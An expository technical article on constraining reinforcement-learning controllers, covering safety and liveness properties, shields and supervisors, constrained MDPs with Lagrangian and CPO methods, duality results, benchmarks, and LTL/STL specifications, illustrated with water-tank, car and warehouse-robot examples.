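# Safety constraints for learned controllers: written formulas and enforcement by supervisors

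## Learning controllers and two ways to constrain them

A controller, such as a thermostat or the software that steers a warehouse robot, is a device or program that repeatedly reads the condition of a system and chooses what to do next. Engineers used to write the rule for choosing by hand. A *learned controller* gets its rule from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. This suits tasks where good behaviour is much easier to score than to describe, such as keeping a walking robot upright.

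Scoring a controller on how well it does its task does not by itself rule out any action, and many learned controllers operate machines that move near people or cost a lot to repair. Designers therefore have to decide what the controller must never do and enforce that decision. They can write the constraint as a formula and train the controller to satisfy it. They can also place a *supervisor*, a human or machine that can block or replace actions, between the controller and the world. Many systems combine the two methods.

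### States, actions and exploration

The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). For a controller that runs the valves of a water tank, S is the set of states, where a state describes everything that matters about the present moment, such as the water level and which valves are open. A is the set of actions, here opening or closing a valve. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores the step.

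The controller's *policy* π assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. One run produces a *trace* s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. The run's *return* is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The learner starts with no information about T or r and can find out what an action is worth only by taking it. This is called *exploration*. A common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best so far, but takes a random one with small probability ε. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) points out that most such methods ignore how dangerous an action is. A learner with no built-in rule against overflowing the tank will therefore overflow it, probably many times, because it can learn that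 overflowing is bad only from the poor rewards that follow. These overflows are harmless in a simulator, but on a real tank they cause spills that someone has to clean up.

Longer training does not fix this, because the learner is trained to maximise an average. García and Fernández reproduce a small example of Heger's from 1994 with two policies. Ignoring a term common to both, the first policy has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, while the second has an expected return of 310 and never returns less than that. A learner that maximises expected return chooses the first.

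Many designers subtract a large penalty from the reward for every overflow. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this can still fail, because a hand-written reward may miss a case that the learner then exploits, and even a correct reward does not guarantee good behaviour in states unlike those seen in training. In its table of method families, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists "none intrinsic" as the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of how the system moves.

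### Safety and liveness

Supervisors can enforce only some kinds of requirements. Computer scientists first drew the relevant distinction for ordinary programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. In their definition, P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into an execution in P. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, says more simply that if an execution violates a safety property, one can point to the place where it does so.

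A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies P. "The tank is eventually full" is a liveness property, because a tank that is still empty after a week could fill later. "The tank is full within ten minutes" is a safety property, because once ten minutes have passed without the tank filling, nothing that happens later can satisfy it.

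Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a tank's outlet must never open before the tank is full, and the tank must eventually fill. The first condition is a safety property, and the second is a liveness property.

A safety property can depend on a sequence of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples, that the level of a water tank never falls below one litre and that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The level can be checked from the current state alone, but checking the valve rule also requires knowing how long the valve has been open. The standard solution is to add a timer to the state, so that the valve rule also becomes a condition on states and actions.

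A supervisor has to act at a definite moment, knowing only the trace so far. A safety property has a last moment at which refusing an action still helps, but a liveness property may not, since each single delay is harmless. Most methods for supervising learned controllers therefore deal with safety properties and rely on the reward to encourage progress on the task.

### Hard, probabilistic and soft constraints

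A constraint must also specify how strictly it applies. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of strictness, using a function c(x, u, w) of the state x, the action u and a random disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. The function is zero or negative when the constraint is satisfied.

- A *hard constraint* requires c ≤ 0 at every time step, without exception.
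- A *probabilistic constraint* requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p, for some stated p below 1.
- A *soft constraint* only discourages violations. Typically the requirement becomes c ≤ ε, where ε measures the excess, and training or planning pays a penalty that grows with ε. Brunke and colleagues also count as soft a limit on the expected total of c over a run.

The probability p in a probabilistic constraint can apply to each step or to the whole run, and the difference is large. The version above applies it to each step. If violations at different steps are independent, a controller that keeps the rule with probability 0.999 per step has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) include a stricter formula, the joint chance constraint, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It bounds the probability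 that the run ever enters an unsafe state. They say it is hard to solve directly, so most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

The appropriate level of constraint depends on how harmful a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as vehicle collisions or breaches of voltage limits in a power system, and notes that they require accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation, for mere preferences, and for recoverable lapses, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

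*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that hard constraints are inadequate in random environments, where the probability of a violation can rarely reach zero. I think the strength of this objection depends on the disturbance.

A hard constraint makes sense if gusts have a known maximum strength, because the controller can keep enough safety margin for the worst one. If the model allows arbitrarily strong gusts, even with very small probability, no controller can meet a hard constraint, so a probabilistic one is more appropriate.

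### Who writes the constraint, and what enforces it

Discussions of safe learning often conflate the question of whether a constraint is written as a formula with the question of whether training or a supervisor enforces it. An *explicit* constraint has a formula that a person can read and check separately from whatever enforces it, while an *implicit* constraint exists only as the set of behaviours that a supervisor allows. The answers to the two questions combine in four ways.

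A formula can constrain a controller through training alone. In constrained policy optimization, one of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues survey, the designer writes a cost function and sets a limit. Training then looks for a high return among policies whose expected total cost stays under that limit. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. After training, nothing checks the policy's actions before they reach the valves. Such methods need no model of the environment because the learner finds out the costs from experience, which also means that it incurs them while it learns.

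A formula can also be used to build a supervisor. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a *shield* from a coarse model of the environment and a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events in a trace. The shield either gives the learner a list of allowed actions at each step or corrects the learner's choice if it is unsafe. It operates from the first step of training and remains in place when the controller is in use.

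Other supervisors work without a written formula. García and Fernández describe teachers who watch a learner and supply an action when they think it necessary. The teacher may be a human or a simple controller, and need not be an expert at the task. If a human teacher stops the robot whenever it gets "too close" to the stairs, the constraint depends on that person's judgment, and nobody can inspect it beforehand. A machine can do something similar by switching to a *backup controller*, a trusted controller that takes over when the supervisor rejects the learned action.

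The remaining combination starts from examples of behaviour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes that the reward is known and infers the constraint from what experts do. Suppose the reward favours short routes and the shortest crosses a lawn, but every expert walks round it. A rule against crossing the lawn would explain the detour. Training can then use the inferred rule like a hand-written one, but the rule is only as good as the demonstrations. If no expert came near a pond, the demonstrations provide little evidence about whether ponds are off limits.

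The explicit and implicit approaches overlap, because engineers usually compute shields from formulas. Many systems have both an explicit constraint and a supervisor, and some are explicit in one part and implicit in another. For example, the predictive safety filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe check a written limit on states and actions along a planned escape route. No formula describes the set of states from which such a route exists, so the filter searches for one each time. The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier functions also advises combining soft penalties in training with a hard filter on the actions that the machine carries out.

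An explicit constraint can be used only if someone can write it. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) find no obvious specification for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. That formula is easy to write and doesn't mention the learned component.

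In 2015, García and Fernández divided the literature differently, into methods that change the objective, such as by adding a constraint or optimising for the worst case, and methods that change exploration, through outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Krasowski and colleagues credit them with the first such clustering. The exploration group includes supervisors, but also methods that only give the learner good examples at the start and never block its actions. The groups overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because a learner with a different objective also explores differently.

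### Safe actions and lasting safety

A supervisor that only checks whether the next state breaks the rule will act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. In an invented example, the controller lowers the car's speed by 1 metre per second, raises it by 1, or leaves it unchanged at the start of each second, and the car travels at the new speed for that second. From 5 metres per second, the car needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres to stop under full braking. If it is still moving at 5 metres per second when it is 9 metres from the edge, it has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer avoid going over.

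So the supervisor needs a set of states, W, that is smaller than "not yet over the edge". Every state in W satisfies the rule and has at least one action that leads only to states in W, whatever the disturbance. Control engineers call W a *control-invariant set*. The *safe-action set* of a state in W consists of all the actions that lead only to states in W. For the car, W contains the states in which the distance to the edge is at least v(v − 1)/2 metres, where v is the speed. At 5 metres per second and 15 metres from the edge, the safe actions are braking and holding speed. At 12 metres, only braking is safe, because holding speed would put the car 7 metres from the edge when it needs 10 metres to stop.

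Lasting safety now follows by induction, in an argument that Krasowski and colleagues give for learned controllers in general:

1. The run starts in a state s₀ in W, so the rule holds at the start.
2. Suppose the state sₜ at step t is in W. Its safe-action set is then not empty, and the supervisor lets only an action from that set through. By definition every state that can follow is in W, so sₜ₊₁ is in W and the rule holds there too.
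3. Hence the rule holds at every step.

The proof does not depend on how the learner picks among the safe actions, so the guarantee covers training as well as use, even if the policy is untrained, half trained or choosing at random. The supervisor's check in Krasowski and colleagues' framework may reject some safe actions, provided that it never accepts an unsafe one and always leaves at least one action to choose. A supervisor that rejects many safe actions is less *permissive*, which reduces performance but not safety.

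The proof needs the system to start inside W. It also needs the *safety model*, the description of the environment that the supervisor uses to look ahead, to include every transition that can really occur. The model can be much cruder than the real system as long as it includes too many possibilities rather than too few. If it leaves one out, the second step of the induction fails. Suppose the road is icy and braking removes only half a metre per second each second. The car, at 5 metres per second and 12 metres from the edge, brakes with the supervisor's approval. A second later it is doing 4.5 metres per second with 7.5 metres left. Even on the model's dry road, it would now need 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8 metres to stop. One approved action has taken the car out of W, the supervisor has no safe action left to allow, and the car goes over the edge even if it brakes all the way.

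## Safety written as a limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP limits the expected total of a cost c(s, a), which is zero when nothing undesirable happens and positive otherwise. For the water tank, the designer might charge 1 for every second of overflow. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

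where d is the limit, or budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Discounting applies to costs too, so late violations count for little. With γ = 0.99, a second of overflow at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total.

A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty for overflowing from the reward has to guess how large the penalty should be. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that there is no simple relation between the size of the penalty and how the trained policy behaves. With a limit, the designer specifies the desired result directly, and the penalty is set during training.

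The best policy under a cost limit may have to choose at random. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short aisle, with a return of 10 and a cost of 2 (it comes too close to workers twice), or a detour, with a return of 4 and no cost. If the limit d is 1, always taking the aisle exceeds it, and always taking the detour meets it but gives a return of only 4. Tossing a fair coin before each trip gives an expected cost of 1 and an expected return of 7, the highest the limit allows.

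### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs put a price λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, on each unit of cost and adjust it during training. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, describe the method in a form that reduces to a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and its total cost C.
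2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the penalised reward r − λc in place of r.
3. Replace λ by max(0, λ + α(C − d)), where α is a step size. The price rises after a violation and falls when the policy spends less than its budget.

In the warehouse, the aisle is worth 10 − 2λ and the detour is worth 4, so the two are equal at λ = 3. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.4, and step 2 always finds the best route for the current λ. The aisle's cost is 1 above the limit, so each round in the aisle adds 0.4 to λ. The robot breaks the limit for eight rounds, as λ rises from 0 to 2.8, and takes the detour when λ reaches 3.2. The detour's cost is 1 below the limit, so λ drops back to 2.8 and the robot returns to the aisle. It then keeps alternating between the two routes.

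The delay arises because λ is roughly a running total of past violations. It starts small however bad the present violation is, and it stays large for a while after the violation has ended. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the same pattern in deep reinforcement learning, where behaviour is unsafe while λ is small and too cautious once it has grown. A larger α shortens the delay but makes the oscillations larger. Girstl and colleagues identify another source of delay. A neural network that has learned to predict penalised rewards has to relearn them after a large change in λ, because its old predictions are then wrong.

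### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, puts the limit inside each policy update. It relies on an identity that predicts the cost of a new policy π′ from the current policy π:

J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The *cost advantage* A_c(s, a) is how much more cost to expect from taking action a in state s and then following π than from following π throughout. E is the average over the states and actions that π′ would produce. Each update searches for the policy with the largest reward advantage among those whose predicted cost is at most d.

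The learner has data only from π, so it has to estimate this average from the states that π visits. This works only if π′ behaves much like π, so CPO confines each update to a *trust region*, a set of policies close to the current one. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the aisle on 30% of trips and an update can change that share by at most 10 percentage points. The share rises to 40%, then to 50%. It stays there, with no need for a multiplier to adjust first, because any further increase would push the predicted cost above 1.

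This holds if the estimates are exact. Belouadah and colleagues say that trust-region methods have theoretical guarantees under idealised assumptions, but that the quadratic problem in each update takes a lot of computation to solve and is sensitive to approximation errors. Wachi and colleagues list no guarantee of optimality or safety for CPO. The two assessments are compatible if the guarantees apply to the exact update, which a working program can only approximate.

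### What duality proves about the final policy

The Lagrangian method replaces a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones, and it is not obvious that solving these gives the same answer. For each nonnegative multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) over all policies. D(λ) is at least the best return achievable within the cost limit d. The *duality gap* is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and that best return.

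In the warehouse, D(λ) is 10 − λ up to λ = 3 and 4 + λ beyond it. Its minimum is 7, which equals the return of the coin-tossing policy, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not choose at random, the best permitted return would be 4 and the gap would be 3.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit, a requirement known as *Slater's condition*. Their proof describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums over this measure. Any mixture of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are the same mixture of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together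 with Slater's condition makes the gap zero.

The theorem covers policies of every possible form. For a neural network that can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), which equals 100ε when γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. Their convergence theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning gets within a fixed distance of the best penalised policy for every penalty weight.

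One test of the method used a grid with a safe bridge and a shorter unsafe one, and required the learner to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap shrank to almost zero. It shrank more slowly when each round used a single approximate policy update. The learner ended up using the safe bridge in both cases, but it could not learn the task when the policy was represented very coarsely.

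The last policy of a training run can be unsafe even when the gap is zero, because the convergence theorem bounds D(λ), not the cost of the current policy. The warehouse robot's multiplier ends up alternating between 2.8 and 3.2, where D(λ) is 7.2, close to the correct value of 7. But the policy alternates between costs of 2 and 0, and if training stops on a round where the cost is 2, the robot goes into service at twice the limit. The zero gap therefore does not support Girstl and colleagues' inference that the Lagrangian method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy.

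Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees apply to a *mixture policy*, which randomly picks one of the policies produced during training. Storing all these policies takes a lot of memory, and the one picked may violate the limit badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy, which the guarantees do not cover.

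Lu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. At λ = 3, every mixture of aisle and detour has the same ordinary penalised return, and this tie makes the robot alternate. The added penalty breaks the tie by making the even mixture the single best choice. They prove that the last policy comes within ε of both the best return and the limit after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The total number of gradient evaluations, including the work inside each round, grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes up to 64 times as many. The proof covers policies stored as tables and log-linear policies, a simple parametric class. It doesn't cover neural networks, but in experiments with them the method performed about as well as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a popular multiplier method.

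### What a limit on the average allows

Even a policy that satisfies the limit exactly can be dangerous. Suppose d = 1 and there is no discounting. Policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B has a 1% chance of a cost of 100 in each episode, independently, and otherwise has a cost of 0. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy the limit, and if their returns are equal, the training objective doesn't favour either. If the cost is litres of water spilled, A leaves a small puddle every time and B occasionally floods the room. Over 100 episodes, B has about a 63% chance of at least one flood.

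Setting d = 0 turns the limit on average cost into a hard constraint. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the cost is zero with probability 1. Both A and B now violate this constraint.

When d = 0, the duality theorem no longer applies, because no policy can have a cost below zero and so Slater's condition fails. The multiplier can rise but never fall, because C − d is never negative. The method can still work, as it does for the warehouse robot, which takes the detour permanently once its multiplier passes 3. But many neural-network policies give every action some probability. If one of those actions has a cost, the expected cost never reaches zero and the multiplier keeps rising for as long as training continues.

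### Other ways to write the constraint

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, including constraints that apply at each step and constraints that must hold *almost surely* (with probability 1). In the table, P is probability, E is expected value, and sums are over the steps t of an episode.

| Formulation | Requirement | Can be converted into |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Expected cost at each step |
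| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ · (1 if sₜ is unsafe, else 0)] ≤ d | Expected total cost |
| Joint chance constraint | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ d | No exact conversion given |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t | – |
| Almost-sure total cost | P(Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 | Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 for every t | Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit |
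| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | – |

Which policy counts as safe can depend on the formulation. Policy A satisfies an almost-sure limit of 1 on the total cost, but policy B does not. Under a joint chance constraint that allows spills in at most 5% of episodes, B is acceptable and A is not, because A spills in every episode.

Assigning a cost of 1 to each visit to an unsafe state turns a limit on visits into a limit on total cost. Converting a limit on the total into limits on single steps requires a record of the remaining budget. Suppose the total cost of an episode may be at most 3 and, without discounting, the first three steps have costs of 1, 0 and 2. The remaining budget is 3 before the first step, then 2, 2 and 0. The total stays within 3 exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. The designer can add this budget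 to the state, just as a timer handles the rule about the valve. The conversion is less useful when the original limit is on an expected total, because the limit at each step then depends on the cost the policy is expected to have accumulated already, so the designer cannot set the step limits in advance.

The survey gives a stricter substitute for the joint chance constraint, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most this number, so keeping the number below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01. The substitute can reject acceptable policies, such as one that enters an unsafe state in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps, which gives an expected count of 0.5. The bound also requires undiscounted costs, because discounting would shrink the count for late violations.

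*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses a related relaxation to train controllers that should stay in a safe set with high probability. The safety guarantee still holds for tasks that end, but for tasks that run indefinitely it holds only up to a chosen time horizon.

Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. Widely used software packages mostly implement limits on total cost, either expected or almost sure.

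### Results on benchmarks and robots

Constrained training can fail on problems that conventional software solves. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine environments from industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing stock, and tested eight constrained algorithms with a cost budget of 25. They computed the best possible reward with an optimisation solver that enforces every constraint. They counted an environment as reasonably solved if an algorithm's reward came within 35% of that optimum and its cost stayed below 25.

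At least one algorithm met this standard in stock management, compressor maintenance, power-plant scheduling and grid storage. None did in fuel and chemical blending or in two versions of chemical-plant scheduling. TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with trust-region updates, stayed within the budget in five environments, more than any other algorithm. CPO did so in four, and two other algorithms did so in one each.

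Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the problems, in which a slight change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks. Costs therefore jump suddenly, and the multiplier receives noisy signals. Training costs were also an unreliable guide to evaluation costs. In the stock problem, the P3O algorithm's evaluation cost differed from its final training cost by more than 100, or four times the budget.

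Belouadah and colleagues tackle the delay in the multiplier. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds a correction that acts as soon as a violation occurs, so the effective price becomes

λ + αw · max(0, g),

where g is the estimated violation and α now sets the strength of the correction. The weight w is about 1/‖∇g‖², where the gradient ∇g measures how strongly small changes to the policy affect its cost. A steep gradient therefore reduces the correction and helps prevent overshooting.

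The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine simulated tasks, five in walking or swimming and four in navigation, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. CSPO's average cost stayed under the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four and CPO on at least four. In a navigation task called PointGoal, CSPO had a return of 23.79 at a cost of 23.7, and CPO had a return of 22.58 at a cost of 26.9. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, CSPO scored about 2,008, while FOCOPS scored 2,871 and also met the limit.

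These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so they show little about the worst cases. CSPO still violates the limit during training. On the Humanoid task, CSPO took an average of about two training epochs to recover where the cost gradient was flat and about six where it was steep.

Researchers have also applied constrained MDPs to *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model the safety requirements, provoke unsafe behaviour, then train the model under cost limits. On tasks in which a mobile robot finds and handles objects, *SafeVLA* reports 83.58% lower violation costs and a 3.85% improvement in task performance.

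Critics attribute the remaining violations to the method. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone usually makes safety a soft objective, and proposes enforcing explicit constraints while the robot operates. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) keep safety in the training but replace the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a learned safety estimate, which determines when the controller is trained to pursue reward and when, near unsafe states, it is trained to recover. Across five benchmarks, they report costs 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's and a success rate 0.13 higher.

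A robot's cost can fall because it found a safer path, or because it stopped before reaching the goal and so had less time to do damage. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore reports cost together with task success and episode length when it tests SafeVLA's trained models.

### Guarantees in training, at convergence and in a single run

Algorithms that learn under an expected-cost limit usually have no proven safety guarantee during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 that learn by interacting with the environment. Only one, DOPE, has such a guarantee, and it covers only the expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit. Of the eight algorithms they list for a fixed almost-sure limit at each step, seven have guarantees both during and after training. Learning from recorded data avoids the problem, since the learner takes no actions while it trains. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses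 another substitute for experience, training robot models on costs that a learned video model predicts, so the result depends on how well that model predicts harm.

Six of the 18 algorithms, including DOPE, have a safety guarantee after convergence. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian have none. A guarantee may not fully cover the controller that goes into service. The proof for NPG-PD, one of the six, covers its mixture policy, but Lu and colleagues found that the algorithm's successive policies oscillated on a small test problem.

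Even a policy that really meets the limit d guarantees little about any single run. Because costs are never negative, the probability that a run costs k or more is at most d/k, by Markov's inequality. With d = 25, a common limit in benchmarks, up to a quarter of runs could cost 100 or more. With d = 1, at most 1% of runs could cost that much, which is exactly how often policy B floods the room.

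## Safety written as a temporal-logic formula

The cost function in a constrained MDP scores one state and one action at a time. Many safety rules concern several steps, such as the rule about the tank's valve, or a rule that a robot must not enter a room before someone has unlocked it. A designer can write such a rule as a formula in temporal logic, and every trace either satisfies or violates the formula.

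### Linear temporal logic

One of the most widely used versions is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trace to a 1977 paper by Pnueli. It starts from *propositions*, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the valve is open". The connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (if … then) combine propositions within a step. Four operators refer to time, and Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, explain them roughly as follows:

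- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always", or "globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually", or "finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

An LTL formula applies to an infinite trace, starting from its first step. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. For example, GF open means that the valve is open infinitely often, while FG open means that from some step on it stays open.

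The formula ¬outlet U full uses "until", written U, to express both halves of the earlier rule about the tank's outlet: the outlet stays shut until the tank is full, and the tank does fill. The second half is a liveness property. "Weak until", written W, drops it, so a designer who writes U but means W adds a liveness property by accident.

### A formula for the water tank

The water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues stores up to 100 litres of hot water. Its controller has to learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter each second. Between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second, whatever the controller does. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one step per second, the formula has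 four parts:

G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Here "close" means that the valve is closed during that second. Under the third part, a valve that is open in one second and closed in the next must stay closed for the two seconds after that, three in all. The fourth part is the same rule for opening.

The formula restricts the valve only after a change, so a valve that is open when the run begins may close after one second. The formula also depends on the length of a step. If the controller acted ten times a second, the parts of the formula about the valve would have to cover 30 steps instead of three.

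### Why the valve rule needs memory

A program can use a *safety automaton* to check whether a trace satisfies a safety formula. The automaton has a finite set of states, some of them marked as safe. It reads the trace one step at a time and changes state according to a fixed table. The trace satisfies the formula if the automaton visits only safe states. Algorithms can test whether an LTL formula is a safety property and, if so, build the automaton.

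For the two valve parts, the automaton has to count how long the valve has kept its present setting. In the table below, O1 means "open for one second so far", O2 means "open for two", and O3 means "open for three or more, so free to close". C1, C2 and C3 have the corresponding meanings for a closed valve. The run starts in C3, with the valve already closed for at least three seconds.

| Present state | Next second open | Next second closed |
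|---|---|---|
| C3 | O1 | C3 |
| O1 | O2 | error |
| O2 | O3 | error |
| O3 | O3 | C1 |
| C1 | error | C2 |
| C2 | error | C3 |
| error | error | error |

The trace open, open, open, closed, closed, closed takes the automaton through O1, O2, O3, C1, C2 and C3, which are all safe, so the trace is permitted. The trace open, open, closed takes it through O1 and O2 to the error state, which no later action can leave.

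Just before the valve closes, it is open in both traces, and the level could be 50 litres in both, since inflow and outflow can balance at 1 litre per second. Closing the valve is allowed in the first trace, where it has been open for three seconds, and forbidden in the second, where it has been open for two. A function whose only inputs are the level and the valve's setting must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

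The remedy is to add the automaton's state to the state of the MDP. This generalizes the timer used for the valve rule and works for any LTL safety formula. It also makes the problem larger, because each combination of level and valve setting becomes several states. The two rules about the level do not need the automaton's state, since the current level alone shows whether they hold.

Formulas with a liveness part need a different machine, a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite trace if it passes through certain states infinitely often.

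### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

LTL does not measure elapsed time, and it treats every proposition as either true or false. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, works with measured quantities such as speed and distance, and its operators can have time limits. With time in seconds, F[0,600](level > 99) requires the level to exceed 99 litres at some point within ten minutes.

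Many uses of STL also rely on a *robustness score*, a number that measures how well a trace satisfies a formula. The score for a comparison such as distance > 5 is distance − 5. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive score means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates the formula, as Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks*.

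Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the rule for an automatic emergency brake in STL:

G(moving → distance > Δ).

While the car is moving, its distance from any obstacle must exceed Δ. Suppose Δ is 5 metres, the car keeps moving at 10 metres per second, and its distances at four successive steps are 12, 9, 6 and 7 metres. Subtracting Δ from each distance gives margins of 7, 4, 1 and 2. The score is the smallest margin, 1, which means the car came within a metre of breaking the rule. If the third distance is 4 metres instead of 6, the third margin and the score are both −1, and the car has broken the rule.

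The score depends only on the worst moment. A car that stays 6 metres from an obstacle for an hour scores 1, the same as a car that comes that close once.

The size of the score can also depend on the choice of units. "If moving, then far enough away" is equivalent to "not moving, or far enough away", so the score at each step is the larger of the scores for those two conditions. If "moving" means speed > 0, then the score for "not moving" is minus the speed. A car moving at 0.2 metres per second, 4 metres from an obstacle, scores −0.2 for speed and −1 for distance, so the step scores −0.2. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same step scores −0.72. The sign does not depend on the units, but a designer who uses the size of the score, for instance as a reward in training, has to scale the quantities first.

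### What a designer can do with a written formula

A formula is separate from the controller, so people and programs can examine it before the machine runs. One automatic test looks for contradictions. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, use a program called Spot, which turns an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton and checks whether the automaton accepts any trace at all. Suppose three engineers each add a rule for the tank:

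- The valve opens at least once: F open.
- The valve is closed whenever the heater is on: G(heater → close).
- The heater is always on: G heater.

Each rule can be satisfied by itself, but no trace satisfies all three. Running the same test on a formula's negation finds formulas that every trace satisfies and that therefore constrain nothing. The test can also check whether two formulas have the same meaning, which they do if no trace satisfies one and violates the other.

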